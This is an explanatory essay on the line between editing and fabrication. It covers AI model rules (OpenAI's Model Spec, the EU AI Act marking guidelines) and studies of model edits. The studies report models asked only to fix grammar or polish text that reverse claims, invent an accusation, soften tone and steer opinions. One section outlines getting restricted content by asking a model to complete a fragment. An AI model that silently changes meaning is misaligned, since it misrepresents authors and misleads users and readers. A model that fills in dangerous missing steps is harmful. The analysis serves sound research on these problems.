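# Where Editing Becomes Fabrication: Drawing the Line in Rules for AI Systems

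## What separates editing from fabrication?

Editing changes an existing text by correcting its spelling, shortening it, translating it or rewording it. Fabrication here means content that someone presents as coming from a text or its author but that has no basis in the text. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, routinely edit text for people. Developers write behavioural rules for how these models should act, and the rules treat editing and fabrication very differently. The two can be hard to tell apart because an edit may leave a text with a claim its author never made. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found large shifts in the meaning of essays even when the model was told to make minimal edits.

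Judging an edit requires comparing it with the source text, which is the text the user gave the system. A meaning-preserving edit changes wording or form, but the intended reader still takes the same thing from the text. A meaning-changing edit alters what the text asserts, how strongly it asserts it, or what it leaves the reader to infer. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) surveys schemes for classifying revisions and traces this distinction to work by Faigley and Witte in 1981. It also finds that many schemes define their categories poorly. Some categories have neither a definition nor an example, and labels such as "Copy-Editing" are considered too broad. A rule that simply permitted copy-editing would have the same weakness, since the word does not specify how far an editor may go.

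### One sentence in seven versions

A single sentence from an imaginary report on a drug trial can illustrate most of the problem. The misspelling is deliberate.

> Early results suggest the drug may lower relapse rates in some adults, but two of the 40 patients stoped treatment because of chest pain.

Suppose that a user asks a model to tidy this sentence, and that the model returns one of the following.

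| Version | What happens to the source text | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "stoped" becomes "stopped" | Correction |
| 2 | The wording is new, the content the same | Rewording |
| 3 | "suggest" becomes "show" and "may lower" becomes "lowers" | Changed strength |
| 4 | The clause about chest pain disappears | Omission |
| 5 | 40 patients become 400 | Changed fact |
| 6 | "lower" becomes "raise" | Reversal |
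| 7 | An investigator's endorsement of the drug appears, which nobody gave | Invention |

Version 2 reads in full:

> Early findings suggest this drug may make relapse less common in some adults, but two of the 40 patients stopped treatment because of chest pain.

Almost every phrase is different, but the claims are the same. The findings are still preliminary, the benefit is still only possible and limited to some adults, and two of the 40 patients still stopped because of chest pain. Version 3 shares far more words with the source but is much less faithful to it.

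In *Same Change, Different Meaning*, Kaliutau (2026) suggests detecting a change of strength by looking for a situation that the source permits and the rewrite rules out. In one example, an AI editor changes a mineral sample's water content from "roughly 1.5 percent" to "exactly 1.5 percent". A true value of 1.49 percent fits the first wording but not the second. Version 3 makes the same kind of change. The source leaves open the possibility that the benefit will vanish in a larger trial, and version 3 rules this out by stating that the drug works. Applying the check doesn't require knowing whether the drug works, and the result would be the same if it did. Kaliutau points out that a stronger claim needs more evidence even when it happens to be true, and the edit supplied none.

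However, the check misses version 4. Deleting a clause only removes a claim, so version 4 rules out nothing that the source allowed, and what remains is as well supported as before. But it can still mislead readers, because a report of a drug's benefits that mentions no side effects suggests that there were none worth mentioning. Omission is also the hardest kind of change to forbid outright, since every summary omits something. Part of the harm in version 5 is that the extra zero makes the drug look ten times safer on this point, since two patients out of 40 is 5 percent and two out of 400 is 0.5 percent.

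*Dancing Between Success and Failure* (2023), a paper on text simplification, labels each edit by whether the result carries less, the same, more or different information. Under this scheme, versions 1 and 2 carry the same information, version 4 less, version 7 more, and versions 5 and 6 different information. Version 3 is hard to place because it is both different from the source and more definite. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes a distinction used in research on language model errors between intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source material, and extrinsic ones, which are fabrications that nobody can verify. Versions 5 and 6 are intrinsic and version 7 is extrinsic. Version 4 is neither, because it contradicts nothing and adds nothing, so a rule built only on those two categories would allow the omission of the chest pain.

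Real edits are often less clear than any of the seven. *WikiAtomicEdits* (2018), a collection of changes to Wikipedia articles, includes a sentence about a woman who "moved to Australia in 1964 and attended the University of New South Wales". An editor moved the date to the end, so it may now apply only to her attending the university and not to her move. The researchers classified the pair as a minor difference or ambiguity.

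### Two questions that are easy to confuse

Whether an edit changes the meaning is independent of whether the result passes for something it is not.

A debating coach might ask a model to reverse the drug-trial sentence so that students can argue the opposite case. The model then produces version 6, and the coach knows the meaning has been reversed because they asked for that. If the same coach asks for a spelling check and receives version 6, the model has presented a reversal as a correction, and the coach has no reason to suspect it. The two cases involve the same text and differ only in what the coach requested and what the model conveys about its answer.

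Conversely, an edit can preserve the meaning and still be presented falsely. Version 2 is a faithful edit, but if a journalist puts it in quotation marks and attributes it to the trial's author, readers will wrongly believe that these were the author's own words. A later section covers how defamation law treats altered quotations like this.

Invented quotations usually fail on both counts, and plausible ones are harder to catch. *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm* (Rosenbaum, 2026) describes a book that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes and still contained 26 quotations that did not hold up, some of them AI hallucinations. An editor who reads for sense and style has no reason to question a quotation that suits the argument around it. Finding the fault requires comparing the quotation with the person's actual words. Techdirt's *hallucinations*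 page carries a June 2026 post by Josh Richman about a news site that, within two months, had quoted five nonexistent experts from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. This is a published example of version 7, though here the organisation is real and only the people are invented.

The reversed sentence does not deceive the debating coach, but it would deceive readers if the coach posted it online as the trial's finding. A rule for a model can cover only what the model tells the user, or it can also cover what the user seems likely to do with the text. The second kind of rule requires much more guesswork.

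### How research rules divide the ground

Science has official definitions of fabrication and falsification, which are useful here because institutions have to apply them to real people. *Public Health Service Policies on Research Misconduct* (2024), a US Department of Health and Human Services regulation, covers research funded by the department's public health agencies and applies to allegations that institutions receive on or after 1 January 2026. It says fabrication "means making up data or results and recording or reporting them". Falsification includes manipulating materials, equipment or processes, or "changing or omitting data or results", so that the record no longer represents the research accurately.

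The drug-trial sentence is a news summary, not a research record, so the comparison is an analogy. The invented endorsement in version 7 resembles fabrication, and the false patient count in version 5 resembles falsification. The definition of falsification explicitly includes omission, so the chest pain left out of version 4 fits here, though it didn't fit the vocabulary of hallucinations. Falsification is defined by its effect, so a researcher may drop or alter a great deal of data for good reasons, as long as the record still represents the research accurately.

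HHS treats fabrication and falsification equally, in that either can be misconduct. If an AI rule has only two categories, editing and fabrication, then falsification, which is an edit gone wrong, has to fit into one of them. The label matters little to the reader, because the figure of 400 patients, if the model passes it off as the source's own, has no more basis in the source than the endorsement has.

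Under the regulation, plagiarism includes copying someone's sentences without credit in a way that "materially misleads the reader regarding the contributions of the author". A plagiarist may preserve the meaning of every sentence, so this offence concerns only the second of the two questions above. The regulation also excludes honest error. A finding of misconduct requires a significant departure from accepted practice, committed intentionally, knowingly or recklessly (with indifference to a known risk). It is doubtful how far these requirements about state of mind apply to a language model, since it is unclear what it would mean for a model to know that it had altered a figure. The definitions of the acts are easier to apply to a model, because anyone can do so by comparing two texts.

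### Small steps and the need for a line

Words such as "accurately" and "significant" do not specify how much change is too much. Philosophers call the underlying problem the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat does not make a heap. If one grain does not, neither do two, and if two do not, neither do three. By the same reasoning, a million grains do not make a heap either, which is absurd.

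According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997, last revised 2025), a sorites argument needs a series of cases ordered along some dimension, neighbours that differ only slightly, and a word that is true of the first case and false of the last. Edits meet all three conditions. An editor could change the claim that the drug "may lower" relapse rates to "could well lower", then to "probably lowers", then to "almost certainly lowers", and finally to "lowers". Many readers would accept each step as a matter of style, but together the steps turn a possibility into a stated fact.

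The argument depends on what philosophers call tolerance, the assumption that if a word applies to one case, it also applies to a case that differs only slightly. A model that edits in several rounds and compares each draft only with the previous one could approve every step on the way to "lowers". Comparing every draft with the source text prevents the steps from adding up unnoticed, though it does not show which step was the first to go too far.

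Philosophers disagree about where the heap argument fails. Some hold that a sharp boundary exists but that we cannot know where it is. Supervaluationists hold that there is a cut-off, but that no claim about exactly where it falls is true. Other theories say that truth comes in degrees, or that the boundary moves with context. A rule-writer doesn't have to choose among these theories, because none of them shows where the line is. Degrees of truth seem the most convenient, since a rule could then use a score, but scoring is difficult when a concept has several dimensions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there may be no answer as to which of two reddish patches is redder when they differ in both hue and brightness. Changes of meaning also vary in more than one way, so it is not obvious whether the overstated benefit in version 3 or the missing side effect in version 4 departs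 further from the source.

Editing and fabrication are still different, as correcting "stoped" is different from inventing an endorsement. LibreTexts' *Drawing the Line* calls it the line-drawing fallacy to infer that two things don't differ because there is no definite line between them. Judges have long taken the same view. Justice Holmes remarked in *Irwin v. Gavit* (1925), a U.S. Supreme Court tax case, that where to draw the line is the question in nearly everything worth arguing in the law, and added, "Day and night, youth and age are only types."

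In conversation, people can usually name the clear cases and say nothing definite about the rest. *Vagueness in Law* (2016), a chapter by the philosopher Diana Raffman, argues that courts cannot do this, because the law requires sharp decisions about cases that differ only slightly. In *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, Endicott (1997) accepts that courts often cannot settle a dispute just by giving effect to what the law requires, and concludes that judges have a separate duty to resolve it anyway. A model that has to return a text is in the court's position. It must hand over the edit without comment, add a warning, or decline.

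A middle category for unclear cases would help, because mistakes at its boundaries would do less harm. If the model asks the user whether "probably lowers" is acceptable, and the question turns out to be needless, the user has lost a few seconds. But the category would replace one blurred boundary with two, since borderline cases have borderline cases of their own, according to another entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

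### Misses and false alarms

Wherever the line goes, a checker that applies it can make two kinds of error. It can miss an edit that changes the meaning, such as version 3, or raise a false alarm by flagging a harmless edit as unfaithful, such as version 2. Either error is easy to avoid alone. A checker that approves everything raises no false alarms, and one that flags every altered character misses nothing but is useless for correcting spelling.

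Kaliutau's experiment, which tested language models as judges of edits, produced both kinds of error. Each judge saw passages in which one qualifier had changed, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all". In one condition the surrounding text was new as well, and a model named GLM 5.3 Flash wrongly approved 18 of 78 of these passages. When the instructions included a short checklist of things to verify, among them certainty, frequency and scope, it approved none of 77. But with the checklist it also rejected 8 of 77 passages that differed from the source only in a heading, which was more than half of the 15 false alarms of this type that four judges produced in the whole experiment. A changed heading is an easy case, and a strict checker seems more likely to go wrong on complete and faithful paraphrases like version 2, which Kaliutau did not test.

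How to weigh the two errors depends on the text. If a model editing a leaflet for patients fails to query the chest pain, someone could take a drug they should avoid, so a few needless queries would be worth it to prevent that. But someone who wants a friendlier email to a colleague will soon tire of a model that queries every synonym.

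## What do current rules for AI systems say about editing?

OpenAI's Model Spec and the European Union's AI Act both treat editing a text differently from adding to it. The Model Spec, a public document that describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, covers what a model may produce and what it should tell the user about its work. The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and the relevant provision determines whether a text needs a machine-readable mark showing that an AI system generated or altered it.

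The wording of the Model Spec can affect what models do. *Introducing the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2024), which announced the first draft, describes plans to use the document as guidance for researchers and for the people who train models through human feedback. OpenAI also wanted to explore how far models could learn from the document directly. If a word such as "transform" has no clear limits, each trainer has to guess what it covers, and the model learns from those guesses.

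### OpenAI's exception for text that the user supplies

The first draft, from May 2024, barred models from producing several kinds of content, including dangerous information and private details about people. It made an exception for transforming or analysing any content the user had supplied. If someone receives a threatening letter in a language they can't read and asks a model to translate it, refusing would protect nobody, since the letter already exists and its recipient needs to know what it says.

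OpenAI narrowed the exception in February 2025. According to AI commentator Mowshowitz's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, the new version still allowed models to transform restricted content, such as hazardous information and sensitive personal data. It did not allow them to transform prohibited content, which included only sexual content involving minors.

OpenAI (2025) set out the exception in more detail in the edition of 27 October 2025, which newer editions have replaced. The exception covered limited requests to translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify, encode or reformat a text, or to improve its grammar. The user had to supply the text itself, not just a title or a link. The model could use only material from the user's input, and could not add new disallowed content, fill in missing parts or refine dangerous details. In the two worked examples, the model should tell a user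 how to ask in German whether cannabis is legal and where to buy it, and should turn an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names, class years and phone numbers.

OpenAI gave two reasons for the exception. A user who already has a piece of content can do little more harm with it in another form, and many other tools can translate, check spelling or change a format. Neither reason holds if "transform" includes adding new material. For example, a user might paste in instructions for making a dangerous chemical, with two steps missing, and ask the model to clean them up. Numbering the existing steps adds no information, but writing the missing ones gives the user what they lacked, which a spell-checker couldn't do. The user might word the request identically in both cases, so the model can't rely on the name of the task. If it did, anyone could obtain forbidden content by supplying a fragment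 and asking for an improved version.

Corrections are a harder case, because they may add almost no text. OpenAI also told the model not to clarify or correct instructions for harmful activities. Changing one digit in a recipe could make a useless procedure work, so the size of an edit is a poor guide to its danger. But the exception allowed the model to improve grammar, which is sometimes enough to clarify an instruction. For example, the unpunctuated line "Stir the mixture when it cools add the powder" could mean that the powder goes in once the mixture has cooled, or that the stirring waits until then, depending on whether the full stop goes after "mixture" or "cools". A model that punctuates the line has to pick one, and may give the user information they did not have.

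The exception prohibits only additions. If a model translates the drug-trial sentence and leaves out the chest pain, everything in the translation still comes from the user's input. This limit is reasonable for a rule about dangerous content, but it means other rules have to cover omissions.

### Staying within the request

The October 2025 edition had a separate rule about overstepping. When a user or developer asked for a translation, an annotation or a change of format, the model was not to change anything else. OpenAI's example is a short piece of code meant to find the smallest number in a list. The code starts from zero and looks for anything lower, so it wrongly returns zero when every number in the list is positive. A developer asks the model to add type labels, which state what kind of data each part of the code handles, and to return only the code. The correct response adds the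 labels and leaves the bug in place, and a response that also fixes the bug violates the rule.

If a user makes the same request in a chat, the model should still leave the bug alone but point it out, because somebody is there to read the comment. When another program will use the output directly, an added remark could break that program, so the model should follow the instruction and return the edit without a warning.

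This rule is stricter than a ban on edits that change meaning. Version 2 of the drug-trial sentence preserves the meaning but replaces almost every phrase, so it would break the rule if the user had asked only for a spelling check. Compliance with such a narrow request is easy to check, because any change other than a corrected spelling is a breach. But many people make vaguer requests, such as "make this read better", which leave it unclear what the model is allowed to change. A user who wants smoother prose has probably not agreed to lose the word "may", but a model could easily treat it as clutter.

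### Honesty about an edited text

In the same edition, OpenAI told models that, by default, they should not mislead users, developers or third parties. It counted as lying both intentionally untrue statements and deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding of the truth. It also told models to be open about their own actions, especially any that a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential.

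Applying this to editing takes care because most of the claims in an edited text are the user's. If a draft gives the number of patients as 60 when the trial had 40, a model that corrects the spelling and leaves the figure alone has not lied about the trial. It has conveyed that the returned text is the user's own with the spelling fixed. Changing "may lower" to "lowers" would make that message false, whether or not the drug works. Telling the user about the change would remove the deception, though the model would still have done more than the user asked.

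Advice that suits a model writing its own answer can also be wrong for an editor. To avoid factual errors, OpenAI told the model to leave out inessential details that it was unsure of. This removes possible mistakes from the model's own answers, but a model that did the same when editing could delete a true statement that the author had checked.

OpenAI allowed a model to invent content if the user knew it was invented. In one of its examples, a user wants made-up government statistics for a satirical article, and the model supplies an unemployment rate and attributes it to the Ministry of Finance. OpenAI did not count this as lying, because the user could not reasonably expect the figure to be true. The same applies to the debating coach who asks for a reversed claim. Readers who later see the false figure outside the satire could reasonably believe it, and OpenAI relied partly on its usage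 policies, which bind the people who use its models, to stop them from misleading others with the output. A model therefore didn't have to predict everything a user might do with a text.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, rules out white lies and false impressions created on purpose through selective framing. The rule on framing could apply to a model that dropped the chest pain to make the drug sound better. These rules apply to sincere assertions, so a persuasive essay or role-play that the user requests is not a lie. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, stay within the scope of what people have asked for, and be honest about what it did and did not do. A model that followed these rules would either keep the word "may" or tell the user it had removed it.

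OpenAI published the current edition of the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe earlier updates in December 2025 and August 2026. The current edition is organised around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that honesty and transparency requires a model to be truthful about its knowledge, its uncertainty and its own actions. Those actions would include any changes the model makes to somebody's text.

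The emphasis on intent could make a model edit more or less cautiously. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand what people intend and value, as well as interpret their specific instructions. A new part of the Spec covers how earlier conversations and stored memories should inform that understanding. Looking beyond the literal request, a model might infer that a user who has often asked for more confident prose would welcome "lowers" in place of "may lower". It might equally infer that a medical researcher would be horrified by the change.

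Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new edition with its predecessor and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. That judgement covers the document as a whole, so individual rules on transforming text may still have been reworded. Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples teach little about difficult cases. The two examples that accompanied the transformation exception in 2025 had the same weakness. Almost anyone would agree to translate a tourist's question about cannabis. An example about a missing side effect or a strengthened claim would have been more useful.

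### The EU's exemption for standard editing

From 2 August 2026, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers (broadly, the companies that develop AI systems and bring them to market) to mark AI-generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. The mark might be a hidden watermark or a note in the file's metadata. Providers must also make sure that people who come across the content have a way to detect the mark.

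The law exempts a system to the extent that it performs an assistive function for standard editing or does not substantially alter the input data "or the semantics thereof". It also exempts systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

In May 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, consulted on a draft of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), and it approved the final text on 20 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they are the most detailed official attempt so far to say where editing stops under the Act.

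Point 89 refers to the three exemptions, and point 90 defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication or distribution without generating new content. This includes removing obvious errors, fitting a text to a layout, making it accessible and following the practices of a particular sector. An edit is no longer standard if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". The Commission gives substantive modifications and structural changes as examples.

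Point 91 uses much the same test to decide whether a system has substantially altered its input. An alteration is substantial if the system has significantly manipulated the input or its semantics, which does little more than replace "substantially" with "significantly". The assessor should consider the format, the type of media, the style and any changes that affect meaning, style or intent. The guidelines do not rank these factors and call for a case-specific assessment. Changes to intent may be harder to judge than changes to meaning or style, because comparing two texts does not always reveal what the author intended. Whoever wrote the drug-trial sentence, for example, might have used "may" after careful thought or out of habit.

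Under point 92, the exemption can cover some of a system's outputs and not others. A chatbot that writes whole articles must mark them, but it does not have to mark a letter in which it corrected only the commas.

The Commission then gives two lists of examples. The table below shows the main entries.

| Medium | No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Correcting grammar and spelling, minor stylistic polishing, translation, transcription of conversations | Summaries, and paraphrases or rewrites that change style, structure and meaning |
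| Images | Minor cropping, removing red-eye, blurring faces, deleting backgrounds, colouring black-and-white pictures | Adding, removing or replacing people or objects so that the meaning changes, swapping faces, altering body shape or skin colour |
| Audio and video | Removing noise, limited stabilisation, minor changes to playback speed | Realistic speech in a particular person's voice, realistic video of events that did not happen |

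The exempt list also includes annotations on medical images and technologies that help people with disabilities communicate, such as a customised synthetic voice. A machine may produce every sound the listener hears from such a voice, but the message comes from the person using it.

### Where the examples pull against each other

Translation is exempt but summarising is not, even though a translation replaces every word of the source and a summary may copy whole sentences from it. The Commission is similarly cautious about summaries in internal data analysis, where systems that extract and structure data fall outside Article 50(2) provided that they do not summarise it.

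A plausible reason for the difference is that a translator tries to carry over everything in a text, whereas anyone who summarises has to choose what to leave out. A summary of the drug trial might omit the chest pain without saying anything false, but a translator who omitted it would plainly have made a mistake. However, the test in points 90 and 91 concerns what has happened to the content, not what each task aims to do. A translation can alter a source's main claims even when a careful summary would convey them accurately. German, for instance, often uses the same verb, *kann*, for both "can" and "may", so a German version of the drug-trial sentence could lead readers to think that researchers have established the drug's effect when the English only raises the possibility.

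Transcription has a similar problem. It normally preserves the speaker's meaning, but a system that mishears "can't" as "can" reverses it. The examples probably describe these tasks when they go well. On that reading, a badly wrong translation would lose the exemption under the general test, but the entry for translation, unlike the entry for polishing, has no such condition.

The Commission's guidelines exempt minor stylistic polishing only if it leaves the "substance, meaning, style or messaging" of the text unchanged. Taken literally, this requires polishing the style without changing it. The Commission presumably means to allow small improvements that leave the overall style recognisable, such as breaking up a long sentence in a formal letter, but not turning the letter into a cheerful advertisement. Most edits for style fall between these two examples, and the guidelines do not specify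 how much change is material.

Inconsistent wording makes the problem worse. Under point 90, an edit goes too far if it materially affects meaning, style *or* intent, so a large enough change of style should be enough. The list of changes that need a mark refers to rewriting that changes style, structure *and* meaning, as though all three had to change. Version 2 of the drug-trial sentence has new wording throughout but the same meaning, so it might need a mark under point 90, though it does not clearly fit the example in the list.

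The Act's wording partly supports counting a change in style as a substantial alteration. It mentions alterations to the input data as well as to its semantics, so a system could in principle alter a text substantially without changing its meaning. But the Commission calls the examples in its second list "semantic changes", so it would be odd to rely on style alone.

The Commission does not treat all added material as new content. Its exempt list includes colouring black-and-white photographs and extending the edges of a picture, even though standard editing is supposed to involve no new content. Both edits add material that the original file does not contain, and a system that colours a photograph may give a coat the wrong colour. The Commission probably exempts these edits because they seldom change what a viewer takes the picture to show. If so, it is judging additions by their effect,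 which is a looser standard than the one OpenAI applied to dangerous text.

### Applying the test automatically

A lawyer can assess one disputed text on its own facts, but a provider whose chatbot returns millions of texts needs software that classifies each one while the chatbot is running. Classification is easier for a product with a separate spell-check button than for a chatbot that accepts any request, because "improve this paragraph" could lead to a corrected comma or a complete rewrite.

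A provider could avoid the decision by marking everything, since exempt text may still be marked. That would prevent misses but cause many false alarms. An essay that a student wrote and a chatbot proofread would carry the same mark as one the chatbot wrote, and a teacher who checked for the mark could wrongly conclude that the chatbot wrote the student's essay.

The problem of small steps also arises when a user asks for several rounds of edits. Point 91 compares the output with the input, but the input to the fifth round may be the output of the fourth, so every round could qualify as a minor alteration. Points 89 to 92 do not specify whether the output should instead be compared with the user's original text, which a system may no longer have.

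### A mark does not certify honesty

Article 50(2) is meant to let people distinguish AI-generated or manipulated content from other content and check its origin. Text of either origin can be true or false. The table below compares the marking test with the separate question of whether the model did what the user asked.

| Request | What the model returns | Did it do what the user asked? | EU mark needed? |
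|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the spelling | "stoped" becomes "stopped" | Yes | No |
| Fix the spelling | A faithful rewording | No | Unclear |
| Fix the spelling | "may lower" becomes "lowers" | No | Probably |
| Translate | An accurate translation | Yes | No |
| Summarise | An accurate summary | Yes | Yes |
| Reverse the claim for a debate | "lower" becomes "raise" | Yes | Yes |

An accurate summary written by a model needs a mark even though nothing about it is dishonest. But if a person invents an endorsement of the drug and has a chatbot correct the spelling, the result needs no mark. Users may never see a mark, because the law requires only that software can read it. A mark also covers the whole output, so it would not show the user that "may" has disappeared from one sentence.

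The Commission also keeps labelling separate from legality, so if someone flags a labelled deep fake (a realistic fake image, recording or video) as unlawful, the label should not influence whether it is. Article 50(4) requires organisations to disclose that a text is AI-generated or manipulated when they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper whose editor reads and approves the sentence stating that the drug "lowers" relapse rates would therefore owe its readers no disclosure under this provision, even though the sentence claims more than the trial found.

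## How often do AI systems change meaning when asked only to edit?

Six studies from 2025 and 2026 address this question, but none measures how often a request for corrections ends in a changed claim. They suggest that the answer depends largely on the request. Models seem to change little when a user asks only for grammar corrections. They change much more when asked to polish or improve a text, and the damage builds up over many edits. Some of the largest reported effects come from tasks where a model writes new text, so they are weaker evidence about editing.

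### Requests to correct grammar

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* uses 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student wrote a first draft, received an expert's comments and revised it. The researchers gave the first drafts to three models, gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku, and compared the results with the students' revisions. They asked for five kinds of revision: improving the essay generally, making "minimal" edits, correcting grammar, completing the essay from its first paragraph, and adding detail to expand it. In the main analysis, the models also received the expert's comments.

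One of the grammar edits reversed a comparison. A student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and concluded that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars. Claude-haiku changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed. It also deleted "perhaps" and added that the transition would last until production costs fell.

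Another student concluded that self-driving cars "will be more of a hindrance to society than a help". After gpt-5-mini revised the essay for grammar, the cars were only "likely" to be a hindrance, and only "in the near term". The model also added a closing recommendation that cautious testing of the technology continue. The student had argued that the tests already under way were proving the cars more dangerous than they were worth.

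The paper states that models frequently changed the author's conclusion, but it gives examples and no count. This could have happened in two of the 86 essays or in 40. The expert's comments also covered claims, evidence and reasoning as well as wording, so a model that received them with a request to revise for grammar had some reason to go beyond grammar.

The paper's appendix gives results with and without the comments. The researchers converted each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers representing the text, to measure how far apart the drafts were. gpt-5-mini's grammar edits moved the essays by 0.042 with the comments and 0.013 without them. For gemini-2.5-flash, the figures were 0.033 and 0.012. These results suggest that much of the movement in the grammar condition came from the comments rather than the request to fix grammar. They don't show how many claims changed, because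 embeddings respond to style as well as meaning.

An explicit limit on the task may help too. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, told three small models to fix only the grammar, spelling and punctuation of short messages. The models changed between 3 and 6 percent of the tokens (words and word fragments). That leaves little room for rewriting, although changing one word can reverse a claim.

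Sung, Csuros and Sung (2025), in *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing*, set no such limit and found much more rewording. Professional proofreaders had already corrected 656 essays by learners of English from ten Asian countries and regions. The researchers asked ChatGPT-4o and two small open models to correct the same essays so that they were fully intelligible. The proofreaders increased the number of distinct words per essay by less than one on average, while the models increased it by 17 to 20.

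This comparison is not quite fair to the models. The proofreaders had instructions not to rewrite the essays, add content or reorganise them, but the models' prompt did not include these limits. Sung and colleagues also measured vocabulary and sentence structure, not whether the edits changed the students' claims. An essay could gain 20 new words and still make the same argument.

Human proofreaders also vary widely in how much they change. Sung and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Harwood in which 14 proofreaders made between 113 and 472 changes to the same essay, and some of the changes introduced new errors. A model that occasionally damages a text may therefore be no worse than some human proofreaders, but none of these studies compares the damage that models and humans do to a text's claims.

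### Requests to polish or improve

The "minimal" edits in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* belong with these broader requests, because the prompt was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." A user who typed that would expect new wording throughout. The paper's claim that even minimal edits cause large shifts in meaning therefore rests on requests to rewrite. Without the expert's comments, gpt-5-mini's "minimal" edits moved the essays by 0.240 under one of the embedding models, nearly five times as far as its grammar edits.

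The researchers also compared how often each word appeared before and after revision, using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two texts use the same words equally often and rises as their word use diverges. The students' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude-haiku averaged 0.476 when it revised the essays generally. All three models averaged at least 0.57 in the "minimal" condition, so they changed the vocabulary more there than claude-haiku did in its general revision.

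The gap between the models and the students is not an error rate, because the students were revising their own work and could make changes that an editor may not. One student's first draft weighed the benefits and risks of self-driving cars and ended with a personal reluctance to buy one. The second draft argued outright that society should not popularise them. The student was free to change position between drafts, but an editor who made the same change would be attributing a view to the student that the first draft did not express.

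Some of the general revisions contain plain fabrication. The same student's essay opens with a car crash in which a roommate's friends slid off a windy, slippery road. gpt-5-mini's revision attributed the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment" and a lapse of attention. The student had listed tiredness, distraction and alcohol as things that affect drivers in general, but had not said that any of them caused this crash. When the researchers asked the model to expand the essay, it also gave the student a memory of "how ordinary that trip felt", although the student had not been in the car. The invented memory is closer to generation, because a request to expand invites new material, but the accusation of impaired driving came from a request simply to revise.

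Chen and Chen studied a subtler change, the loss of signals readers use to judge a writer's mood. They collected messages that people had already rated for qualities such as toxicity, politeness and distress, then asked four small open models, "Please polish this message before I send it. Keep its meaning." A separate model, trained on human ratings, scored each message before and after polishing. If its scores tracked the human ratings of the originals equally well before and after, the polishing had preserved the signal completely.

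| Treatment | Tokens changed | Toxicity signal kept | Politeness signal kept | Topic kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polishing by Qwen3-14B | 10% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Machine translation into German and back | 21% | 92% | 89% | 98% |
| Polishing by Llama-3.1-8B | 36% | 42% | 67% | 98% |

Rewording alone does not account for the loss, as the translation row shows. Translating a message into German and back changed twice as many tokens as Qwen3-14B did, yet preserved nearly as much of the toxicity signal. Llama-3.1-8B removed profanity from 82 percent of the messages that contained it, along with most exclamation marks and words such as "very", all of which usually mark a message as hostile. When Chen and Chen retrained the scoring model on polished messages, they recovered only 39 percent of the lost toxicity signal, because mild and hostile messages had become nearly identical.

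Whether this counts as a change of meaning depends on what the sender wanted. Someone who asks for help with an angry email may be glad to lose the insults. But in one of the examples, Llama-3.1-8B changed "some drunk moron will start another one soon" to "it's only a matter of time before another incident occurs". The new version is politer, but it also drops the claim that a drunk person will be responsible.

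Qwen3-14B provides the best evidence of faithful polishing in these studies, preserving between 94 and 105 percent of each of the six social signals. A score above 100 means that the scoring model did slightly better on the polished messages. But the test covers only tone and broad subject matter, so changing 40 patients to 400 would not lower a model's score on any of these measures.

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the opinion a text expresses. They asked nine models to improve Twitter posts on contested subjects, including abortion, feminism and climate change, while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. For each subject they used up to 200 posts in favour and as many against. Software then scored every post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), based on whether its embedding was closer to those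 of posts that people had labelled "against" or "in favour".

The edits moved opinions in consistent directions. One model, gemma-3-12b-it, shifted posts towards "in favour" on every subject except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". Other models showed similar patterns, with a few exceptions. In the main analysis, the researchers left out any edited post that had switched sides, reasoning that a user would notice and reject it. This analysis therefore measures only changes in the strength of an opinion, but the results were similar when the researchers included those posts.

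Style could still explain part of this movement. If the posts on one side of a subject were more carefully written to begin with, polishing any post would make it look more like them. But this is less likely to be the whole explanation, because the shifts changed in the expected directions when the researchers added political viewpoints to the models' instructions. For example, more conservative instructions weakened and eventually reversed the shift in favour of abortion.

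A small shift in one post may matter little to its author, but Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that many such shifts can add up across a social network. In their mathematical model, people hold partly to their initial opinion and partly adopt the opinions they see around them, which an AI system has edited. For a group in which everyone starts with the same opinion, the rule reduces to:

> new opinion = *s* × initial opinion + (1 − *s*) × edited version of the current opinion

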